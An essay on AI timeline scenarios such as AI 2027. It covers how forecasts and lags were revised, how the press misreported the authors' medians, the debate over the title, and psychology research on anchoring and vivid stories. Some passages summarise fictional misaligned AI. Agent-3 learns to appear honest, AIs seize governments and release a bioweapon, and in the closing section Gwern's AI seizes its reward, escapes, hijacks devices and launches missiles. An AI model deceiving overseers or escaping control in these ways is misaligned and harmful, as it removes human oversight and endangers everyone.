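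Any verdict in July 2027 will depend on who has access to the evidence. Greenblatt thought employees of AI companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether AI could do their research for them, but that the other two abilities would take longer to judge and outsiders might have to wait for the strongest models to be released. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. If it does, and if the evaluators can publish their findings, they could settle a dated prediction and also say when the milestone that starts a scenario's clock was reached.

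## How scenarios go out of date and are revised

Authors usually change their minds long before anyone can check whether a prediction came true. A scenario's arrival date, or the lags between its milestones, may stop being its author's best guess. The facts it assumes can change too, such as who governs, which companies lead and how many chips they own.

### The arrival date

AI Futures Project has published a record of how its authors' median forecasts for AGI changed, and the table adds the project's 2026 updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

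| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | AGI | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | AGI (for Lifland, transformative AI) | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
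| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved 40 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2020, then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. The early figures are rough. In 2018 he gave only a 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040, from which the project estimated that his median might have been about 2070. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of the drop from 2050 to 2030 may reflect a change in the event he was forecasting. A forecast he made in November 2023, also for 2027, was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

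Forecasts can also be compared by how far away they put the event. Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. A year later, his median was almost five years away, slightly further than when he first said 2027.

Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2031 in four years and then back to 2035. Some of these changes were responses to news about AI. In 2022, for instance, AI did far better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But an arrival date can also go out of date when nothing has happened in the world. He thinks he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and he moved to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the team had corrected its own model.

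In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their January dates for both the automated coder and AGI about a year and a half earlier. New data had persuaded Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, so ten more doublings would take 40 months instead of 55. He also changed his view of how good an automated coder has to be, lowering the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate.

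The largest recent change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%.

The November forecast is for a different event than the last rows of the table. But if AI masters coding before the rest of research, as it does in the team's model, the automated coder should also arrive by the end of 2027. That would put Lifland's median for the automated coder at least two years earlier than it was twelve weeks before.

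In *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027. The authors' median forecasts were already later than that at publication, and they moved even later for most of 2025. Nineteen months after publication, their forecast was close to the story's date again.

### The lags

Lags change too, and for Lifland they changed about as much as the arrival date. In April 2025 he put AGI one year after the superhuman coder. By January 2026 his medians for the automated coder and AGI were about three years apart. Part of the increase came from counting from an easier milestone, and part from a new model in which takeoff was slower. Over the same nine months, his date for automated coding moved from 2030 to early 2032. (The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the median lag.)

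Kokotajlo's gap was only about a year in January 2026, and it stayed about the same in April, when his two dates moved together. Two colleagues using the same model at the same time therefore had gaps of about one year and three years. Someone writing a milestone-indexed scenario that January would have had to choose between those gaps.

No one can test a lag against events until its starting milestone has been reached, so authors mostly revise lags when they change their theory of takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, added training time to a lag even though no AI had failed to reach a milestone on time. A lag can look current for years simply because its author hasn't reconsidered it.

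### Aging before publication

The facts around a scenario start to change while its authors are still writing. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank that published the five futures of Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025. Outside experts saw a first draft in September and took part in structured feedback sessions in November, and some sent further comments between January and April.

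During those months, Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivaled American ones and that anyone could download. CFG revised its scenarios and gave "Takeoff" a new ending, in which AI development is spread across more companies and countries. The election result, which was publicly known about five months before the project ended, had been on CFG's original list of 25 factors that might shape the future of AI.

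The late changes did not go through another round of structured feedback, which CFG listed as a limitation. It also warned that the likely course of AI can change substantially in even one or two months. At that rate, it could change four or more times during an eight-month project.

The team began the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in January 2024, fifteen months before publication. At the start, Lifland's median was 2038, more than a decade later than the story's setting. By publication it had moved to 2031, while Kokotajlo's had moved from 2027 to 2028.

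Writing a scenario faster helps keep it current, but parts can still be out of date by the time it is published. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, took three Sundays to write. In it the superhuman coder arrives in January 2033. Dean thought some details were already out of date when the story was posted. For example, the story has China catching up quickly in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Dean had written this as a median forecast, but writing the story prompted more research, and after talking to experts Dean thought there was only about a 30% chance of China moving that fast.

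Scenarios go out of date more slowly when they are less specific. *AI 2027* uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, so the story still works if a different real company takes the lead. Dean made JD Vance president in 2029 and guessed that Alphabet, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI would be the four big winners from AI. Those details are more informative, but a single election could make much of the story obsolete.

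### Ways to revise

The simplest way to revise a scenario is to add notes and leave the story unchanged, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did with *AI 2027*. In July 2025 they wrote that changes to their forecast had pushed its median back by a year and a half. They added the note about their medians in November and replaced the faulty graph in December. Others can still grade the predictions because the story keeps them in their original form.

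Notes go out of date as well. In December 2026, someone who reads only the July 2025 note will think the authors expect the superhuman coder later than the story does, although their latest forecast is close to the story's dates. The project's record of past forecasts opens with a note that sends readers to the project's views as of April 2026, which two later updates have replaced. The November 2025 note avoids the problem by linking to the latest forecasts instead of stating them.

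Writing a new scenario takes much more work. In 2025 Kokotajlo spoke of a version with later dates, "AI 2032", but it appears never to have been published as a full scenario. The AI Futures Project spent most of the following year on *AI 2040* instead. Afterward it was unsure about starting another big scenario because "these megaprojects take so much time". Dean's story is the closest thing to an AI 2032.

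That story was soon out of date. Its AIs speed up AI research by 40% in the first half of 2030, but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Dean, estimated that AI was already speeding up overall progress by 70%. If the team had replaced *AI 2027* with a full 2032 scenario in late 2025, a year later the replacement would have been further from their own forecast than the original was. They were partly lucky, since the evidence could have kept pointing to later dates, but their experience is a good argument against rewriting a long story every time a median forecast changes.

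A recommendation such as *AI 2040* can also go out of date. *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if its plan were not followed. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the American and Chinese governments may have much less time to reach an agreement. An early arrival that would make a forecast inaccurate could therefore make a plan impossible to carry out.

Updating a separate model is quicker than rewriting a story. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to revise their forecasts every quarter. The next update came in mid-August, delayed by *AI 2040* and by changes to the model. The team published the following one in November and warned that it might contain errors because they had rushed it.

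A model update can list which inputs changed and give a range instead of a single year. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. But the model doesn't include the president, spies or Taiwan, so readers have to work out for themselves what the new dates mean for the story. The team also changes the model between updates, which may account for part of any difference between two dates.

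An author can also leave the revising to readers. Vintage Data's *A Realistic AI Timeline* (2025) is by a developer who trains language models. The developer chose a fast timeline out of "formal convenience" and told readers they could multiply the years by two or even ten "and still be in the right". The scenario begins in 2026, when small specialized AIs spread through industry. By 2028 companies are training AIs inside simulations of their own products. In 2030 a small lab builds the first AGI, which does badly on every test and gets little attention.

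When the piece was written in mid-2025, AGI in 2030 was about five years away. Doubling that time gives 2035, and multiplying it by ten gives 2075, a date nobody could show to be too early until it arrived. A pace multiplier also stretches dates, but a grader calculates it from events, whereas readers who stretch the forecast this way can pick any factor.

Some details stop making sense when a scenario's timeline is stretched. Vintage Data describes OpenAI serving more than 2 billion users in May 2028 while GPT-6 is "delayed again". Stretching the timeline by a factor of ten would move that delay to about 2054.

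Stretching a scenario's timeline also can't fix a wrong explanation. Vintage Data predicted that generative AI revenue would grow 10 to 100 times in 2026, from a base of about $10 billion. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion in annualized revenue, so this prediction needed no extra time. But the explanation behind it was mostly wrong. In the scenario, large general-purpose models don't work well enough and the money comes from small specialized ones, whereas the two companies made their money mainly from large general-purpose models.

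When a publisher releases several scenarios at once, readers can also discard the ones that fail. CFG built its set from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It ruled out the implausible and less useful ones and grouped the rest. Each time events answer a question, half of the remaining combinations drop out, so the full 512 would fall to 256, then to 128.

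CFG's *The future of AI* lists the assumptions behind each scenario. The "Plateau" scenario assumes that AI runs short of good training data and that private funding for huge new data centers dries up. It has progress slowing further by late 2026. In reality, progress at Anthropic had probably sped up by then, according to METR's October assessment. Readers can set "Plateau" aside and keep the other four scenarios. Discarding scenarios this way works only if the set includes a future close to the real one.

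### Moving *AI 2027* to 2029

Suppose the superhuman coder arrives in March 2029, and an editor adds two years to every date in *AI 2027*. The table shows what happens to some of the details.

| Detail in *AI 2027* | New date | What the editor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder in March 2027, AI researcher in August, superintelligence in December | March, August and December 2029 | Keep the order and estimate the gaps again |
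| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | Late 2028 | Add a presidential election |
| The president decides against major action on OpenBrain in February 2027 | February 2029 | Introduce a new president, a month into the job |
| OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027 | June 2029 | Recalculate from a larger stock of chips |
| Taiwan's TSMC supplies over 80% of American AI chips in August 2027 | August 2029 | Find out where new factories have opened |

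The order in which capabilities arrive still holds when the story's dates change, because it depends on how AIs learn. In the story, coding comes first because an AI can quickly find out whether its code works. Choosing good experiments is harder to train because results take longer and there is less data. The story's main safety problem would be the same in 2029 as in 2027 for a similar reason. OpenBrain can train Agent-3 to be honest only where it can check the answers, so elsewhere Agent-3 may just be learning to look honest.

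The scenario's politics no longer work if its events are moved two years later. In July 2027, 16 months before a presidential election, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3 while 60% of the public disapproves of the company. If the release moved to July 2029, it would come eight months after an election, and a new president would have much less reason to fear the voters. The job losses and protests of late 2026 would fall during the 2028 campaign, so both candidates would have to take positions on AI, and the winner might already have promised to restrict it. Dean had to invent two presidential elections to reach 2033, and AI is the most important issue in the second.

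The chip figures are harder to revise. According to CFG, *AI 2027* projected that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 each year. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by about 11.6. OpenBrain runs its 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute, so by June 2029 the same share could run about 2.9 million. That is probably too many, because CFG expected shortages of electricity and chip factories to slow growth.

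The number of copies is also too high if the coder was late because it had to be a much bigger model. Each copy would then use more computing power, and OpenBrain might not be able to run more copies than before. If the coder was instead late because researchers took two more years to find the right algorithm, OpenBrain could run millions of copies as soon as they found it. The editor has to decide what caused the delay before filling in the number, and the two causes could lead to very different takeoffs.

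A delay might even change who wins. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power in August 2027 and China has 10%, and Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan to cut off American chips. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, both countries have had time to build factories, so American companies lose only 40% of their supply of new chips when China blockades Taiwan in late 2034. In the branch where takeoff is slow, China overtakes the United States in chip production and reaches superintelligence first. Dean's later doubts about Chinese lithography make this less likely, but an editor who delays the events of a scenario can't assume that China will still be short of chips.

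Kokotajlo thought in 2025 that the world would not look so different in 2029 or 2032. That is reasonable for the technical part of the story, but the political part depends on particular people and on a balance of power between two countries, and both can change in two years.

Milestone-indexed scenarios can also go out of date, as the same example shows. Suppose the editor deletes the years from *AI 2027* and calls March 2027 "month 0". The story can no longer be wrong about when the coder arrives. But in month 5 China still has 10% of the world's computing power and TSMC still makes most American AI chips. Without the date, readers can't easily tell that these are estimates for August 2027. The lags between milestones also still come from a forecast that its authors replaced eight months later.

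An editor could also delete the surrounding facts and keep only the order in which AIs gain their abilities. That version would age very slowly, but it would have no theft, president or arms race, which are much of the reason to write a scenario instead of a list of milestones. It is better to keep the facts and state them as conditions, such as China having about a tenth of the world's computing power when the coder arrives. Readers in 2032 could then check whether that was still true and know which parts of the story to distrust.

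## How readers and the press take a printed year

Many people know only the title of *AI 2027*, which gives the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, though none of them was confident in it. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the lead author had pushed back his prediction, but most of them reached that conclusion by comparing 2027 with a different kind of number.

### A delay in the news

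The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It reported that he and his co-authors had named 2027 as the year AI would code autonomously, but now expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

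The article also quoted a post in which Kokotajlo said the team's timelines were "longer than 2027 when we published" and now "a bit longer still". It left out the next part of the post, where, according to AI Futures Project, he gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

The 2034 figure apparently came from the website of the AI Futures Model, which at the time showed results for Lifland's inputs by default. Those results came from setting every input to its median, so they weren't medians either. The median date from many runs with varied inputs can be quite different.

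The newspapers had compared the team's most likely year, 2027, with a model result of 2034 that was based on one author's inputs, and had attributed that result to another author. That comparison gives a delay of seven years. Medians for the same event moved less. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half.

AI Futures Project listed the errors by outlet, naming the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post.

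| Error | Guardian | Independent | Inc | Daily Mirror | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident in 2027 | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Compared the old most likely year with the new model's output | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | | | | | Yes |
| Took the result for Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

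Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was the least accurate about the scenario. It began by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. The month may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the authors as "backpedaling". Its writer did try to correct the impression that they had been certain, explaining that 2027 had been "only a central estimate". But a central estimate would normally be a median, and the authors' medians were later than 2027.

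The mistake was still circulating nine months later. On October 12, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median had actually moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030. The article also applied the 2034 date to AGI, while the Guardian had given it for superintelligence.

Kokotajlo had also moved his dates earlier twice since January. He and his colleagues had subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Four weeks after Voss's article, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, the year in the title.

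The press was right to report in January that the forecasts had moved later. But the Guardian also linked the change to growing doubts about whether AGI was close, quoting an AI risk expert who said many people were pushing back their dates because AI's abilities were so uneven. A revised forecast is weaker evidence about AI than this suggests, since part of Lifland's change came from correcting the team's own model.

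### Why the mistake was easy to make

AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called comparing its old and new forecasts "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A journalist who wanted to compare the old and new medians, or the old and new most likely years, would have had to search for one of the two numbers. The project also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default, although the original page had said whose inputs it was using.

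On November 22, 2025, about six weeks before the Guardian's story spread, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". One reason the note didn't help may be that it gives no year for the old medians, only a link to a page about lopsided distributions, so even a careful reporter would have had 2027 as the only old number to use.

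The phrase "most likely" is misleading. In everyday speech it suggests that AGI will probably arrive in 2027, but the most likely of many possible years can still be unlikely.

A reader of the project's correction suggested that the project use probability words more consistently, and pointed to the idea of "words of estimative probability", the title of a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 Kent's office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A standard vocabulary would help with phrases like "serious possibility", but it would not stop a reader from comparing a mode with a median.

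AI 2027 did more to show doubt about what would happen than about when. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were. But both endings branch off from the same events in 2027, so offering two did not show any doubt about the year. The scenario did express that doubt in several places, and the launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Few people who heard only the title would have seen these caveats.

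A year in the title also draws attention to the arrival date and away from the lag. AI Futures Project considers takeoff "at least as important" to forecast as the arrival of AGI, but says it gets far less attention. The project's correction was mostly about arrival dates because the articles it responded to had focused on them.

### The argument over the title

When the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast Interesting Times, he introduced the scenario as a forecast that "some kind of machine god" may be with us by 2027. He kept the "may", but the year was the only specific detail in his introduction. People who work on AI safety have since argued about whether the year should have been in the title.

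In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) criticized the funder Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* for having relied on a 2020 estimate that put AGI about 30 years away. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. A commenter replied that people can also be wrong by expecting AI too soon, and gave as examples *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, none of them from fringe figures.

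Yudkowsky answered that he had shaken his head at the title *AI 2027*. He thought it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to make any difference.

Yudkowsky's objection to the title surprised Kokotajlo. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on, before the project had a title, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that they would have chosen a different one if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. In a team survey to pick the name, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight he thought only the third would have been better than *AI 2027*.

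Daniel Kokotajlo's first choice of title echoed *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario, which stopped before the end of the story. He saw the new project as keeping a promise to finish it. Discussions within the team also persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year.

"What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have had its own problems. One commenter pointed out that the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about how and when powerful AI arrives. Another participant recalled that the survey had paired this title with the web address superintelligence2027.com. Readers would still have seen the year, but journalists might have been less likely to treat it as the main claim.

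Other replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended a dated title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that people who believe AI will arrive that soon should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and correct the forecasters if they are wrong. This is a good argument for stating a sincere forecast, but it doesn't quite justify the title, because the authors' own medians were later than 2027. A title that followed Habryka's rule could as easily have named a later year.

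A commenter, Boaz, thought the timelines in *AI 2027* were too aggressive but told the authors not to worry much about the title. Boaz argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a "normal technology", nobody will hold the title against them, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped. The second half of this argument is weaker, because if progress were clearly visible but slow in 2027, two more years could decide whether the forecast looked early or wrong.

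Boaz and Yudkowsky both expected people to judge the forecast in 2027. The press judged it in January 2026, when it treated a change in the forecast as a failure of the original. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the superhuman AI researcher, the title may look much better at the end of 2027 than it did that January.

Another commenter considered the title a success because no alternative would have drawn as much attention. The Guardian reported that US Vice President JD Vance had appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview the month after it came out. Nobody can say how much the title contributed to this attention, because the scenario came out under only one name.

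Readers may supply a year when an author leaves one out. Yudkowsky had said that "I don't know" is better than a bad estimate, but the commenter who brought up *AI 2027* worked out a date for him anyway, based on a bet and a remark he had made. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he had written that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. The commenter calculated that such a child would start in September 2028 and read the remark as a median of late 2028.

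### Changing the name, or keeping it

In 2025 a reader suggested that the authors rename the published scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027", and sum up their new view in a few words, such as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". The authors' views had changed, but most people had not noticed. The reader predicted that when people did notice, they would think the authors were changing their prediction to fit the evidence. The authors could avoid this by publicizing the change themselves, though the reader admitted that some people would still say they had backed out.

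Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought renaming the scenario had serious drawbacks as a way to publicize what the team had been saying from the beginning. Still, he added that "maybe we just need to suck it up and do it". He preferred to explain the changes in a blog post and publish the planned 2032 scenario. He wanted to eventually have several scenarios online at once, because it would be too hard to keep changing one to match the team's current views.

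The reader agreed that another scenario would work about as well, but thought a title should be the best possible summary because many people will remember nothing else. The coverage in January 2026 matched the prediction almost exactly, including eWeek's "backpedaling". The team had not changed the name, and the 2032 scenario did not appear. Changing the name to *AI 2028* would have left it out of date within months, as Kokotajlo's median moved toward 2030. A title without a year would have avoided that problem.

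The team's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title, although it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Someone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the team has pushed its prediction back 13 years.

Some readers also treat a later revision as a sign of bad faith, although forecasts would be worse without revision. After Kokotajlo said in an online discussion that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, someone asked whether *AI 2027* had honestly reflected his opinions when he published it. He replied that the draft had been finished in December 2024 and then edited for months.

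A printed year also gives readers a deadline. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a skeptic, uses it to make rival predictions. The market for AI companions will at least double, a few big-budget games will include characters run by language models, and none of the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* will happen. This kind of challenge would be much harder to settle if the story had no dates.

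A printed year can also become a deadline for forecasters who never agreed to it. In another online discussion, one participant treated 2028 as the time to judge whether AI was arriving much more slowly than expected. Another objected that *AI 2027* was unusually aggressive, that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 more likely, and that according to about 80% of recorded predictions, 2028 would be too early to judge. If 2027 passes without AGI, forecasters who expected it in the 2030s may lose credibility too.

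### What psychologists have measured

No one seems to have run an experiment comparing how readers respond to the same AI scenario with and without dates. Psychologists have studied how people respond to numbers, dates and vivid stories in general, but applying their results to AI scenarios is an inference.

People's estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues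 repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found larger effects than the original research on those questions had.

People who hear the title *AI 2027* before they have thought about when AGI will arrive will probably give an earlier year than they otherwise would. Some of that shift is reasonable, because the title reflects the views of people who have studied the subject, whereas the wheel was plainly random. The bias would therefore be hard to separate from sensible learning in an experiment on a real forecast. A milestone-indexed scenario gives readers no year to anchor on, but "superintelligence within a year of the superhuman coder" could similarly anchor their estimates of the lag between those two milestones.

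A second effect depends on how a time is described. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between smaller amounts of money sooner and larger amounts later. Researchers can use such choices to calculate a discount rate, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as it moves into the future. For example, someone who values $125 in a year the same as $100 today has a rate of 25%. Read and colleagues found lower rates when they gave a time as a calendar date, such as "on October 17", than when they gave the same time as a delay, such as "in six months". People gave the future more weight when it had a date. One explanation is that a delay makes them think about the wait.

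If the same is true of dangers, readers should take "superintelligence in December 2027" more seriously than "superintelligence in a year", even though both mean the same thing in December 2026, and that is a reason to print dates. But the participants were choosing between sums of money, and people may treat a threat differently. The experiment also compared dates with delays counted from the present. A milestone-indexed scenario counts from an event that may never happen, so the result is weak evidence of how readers would respond to "a year after AI research is automated".

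Other experiments concern detailed stories, with or without dates. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one test, in July 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters and planners to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension of relations would follow, also in 1983. The two groups totaled 115 people.

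An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, which could happen for any reason. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for both events together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

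*AI 2027* supplies such reasons throughout. For example, China steals Agent-2, which makes the race closer and so makes it harder for OpenBrain to slow down. Each link makes the next more believable, even though it makes the whole story less probable. A milestone-indexed scenario with the same plot would have the same effect, since the theft explains the closer race whether or not it happens in February 2027. The experiment can't show whether a date adds to the illusion, because both groups were given the same year.

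Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people just before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. A second experiment, about a college football team's next season, had a similar result. The participants had learned nothing new about the election or the team, so the effect came from imagining the outcome.

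This suggests a vivid scenario would make readers expect AI takeover more than a dry argument would, which is close to what Lifland hoped for. But the effect can reverse when a story is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), describes a study in which students were told about an invented illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the illness made students who read the familiar list think they were more likely to catch it, but made those who read the vague list think they were less likely to.

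The early chapters of *AI 2027*, with their unreliable assistants and worried programmers, feel familiar. The later ones, in which AIs take over governments and release a biological weapon, are much harder to picture. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed several of the scenario's conclusions as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to the Guardian. Lifland told AXRP that adding more strange events would have given critics more to attack. Setting the story in the near future may help readers picture it, because they can start from companies and politicians they already know. It may also make the strange parts stand out more.

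Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could give randomly chosen groups the same short scenario with calendar dates, or with times counted from either the present or a milestone. They could then ask each reader when AGI will arrive, how long takeoff will last and how confident the authors seem to be. A few months later, they could tell everyone that the authors had moved their median forecast by two years, and ask whether the scenario had been wrong. Another group could see only the title, since many people with an opinion about *AI 2027* have probably seen nothing more.

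## How the choice shapes the story, and scenarios that use both clocks

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, one year at a time. He started with a history of 2022 and took each year as given when he wrote the next, up to 2026. He and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in the same way, but they started over many times until they had a version they found plausible.

### Writing forward from the present

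Someone who writes this way can't skip the uneventful periods, because each period has to follow from the one before. In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense quietly gives OpenBrain a contract in late 2026. In February 2027, the president decides against nationalizing the company and instead adds security requirements to the contract. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to get a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some people who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might leak, just as its safety team is struggling to tell whether Agent-3 is honest. A writer who began with the superhuman coder could have mentioned the clearances in one sentence without working out who would lose their jobs.

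The method also ties the story to existing institutions, because the first chapter has to start from the present world. OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's equivalent institute learns nothing about Agent-3, because OpenBrain promised to share models before deployment and counts only external releases as deployment. Writers find such loopholes by asking how an ordinary agreement would work under pressure.

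Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. That may be true of the plot, but they had a date in mind, since they set takeoff in 2027, Kokotajlo's median when they started. Writing forward helped them work out how the world might reach that point, but it didn't independently test whether 2027 was the right year.

The chapters cover less time as AI speeds up research. Five chapters cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and then each month of 2027 gets its own. For some chapters, the table shows how many months of research on algorithms people would have needed to make the same progress without AI, which is the time the chapter covers multiplied by the speedup in the story.

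| Chapter | Length | Speedup from AI | Equivalent human-only research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | about 4 months | 1.5 | 6 months |
| January 2027 | 1 month | 3 | 3 months |
| March 2027 | 1 month | 4 | 4 months |
| August 2027 | 1 month | 25 | 25 months |
| September 2027 | 1 month | about 50 | about 50 months |

Until the spring of 2027, chapters cover less time as research speeds up, so each contains roughly the same amount of research. By September, a single chapter covers four years of research. At six months of research per chapter, September would need about eight chapters of less than four days each.

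In the ending where the race continues, the chapters after December 2027 again cover longer periods, a year each, although AI is more capable than ever. The time a chapter covers seems to depend more on how much people still have to decide than on how fast AI is improving. Presidents and company boards can do something important in a month, but by 2028 the AIs make most of the decisions that matter, so a reader interested in what people could do differently has less to learn from each month.

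### From one second to one month

Gwern's headings run from a second to a century, and each covers a much longer time than the one before. The first moments can therefore take up as much of the page as later days.

In Gwern's story, the first second gets five paragraphs, more than the Wednesday and Thursday of the following week combined, though humanity "crashes offline" on that Thursday. The five paragraphs mostly explain how the AI works, why the researcher is running the experiment and which rules he is avoiding, rather than what happens in that second, because a story that starts at zero has nowhere earlier to put its background.

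Most of the text comes under the headings "1 Day" and "1 Week". At three in the morning, with nobody watching, the AI works out that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is a piece of software it could seize. It escapes through a badly coded website. Gwern splits the week into days. On Saturday the AI buys computing power with money from a cryptocurrency it has drained, and on Sunday it takes over about a billion devices. The month that follows gets only a few short paragraphs and ends with the launch of the world's remaining nuclear missiles.

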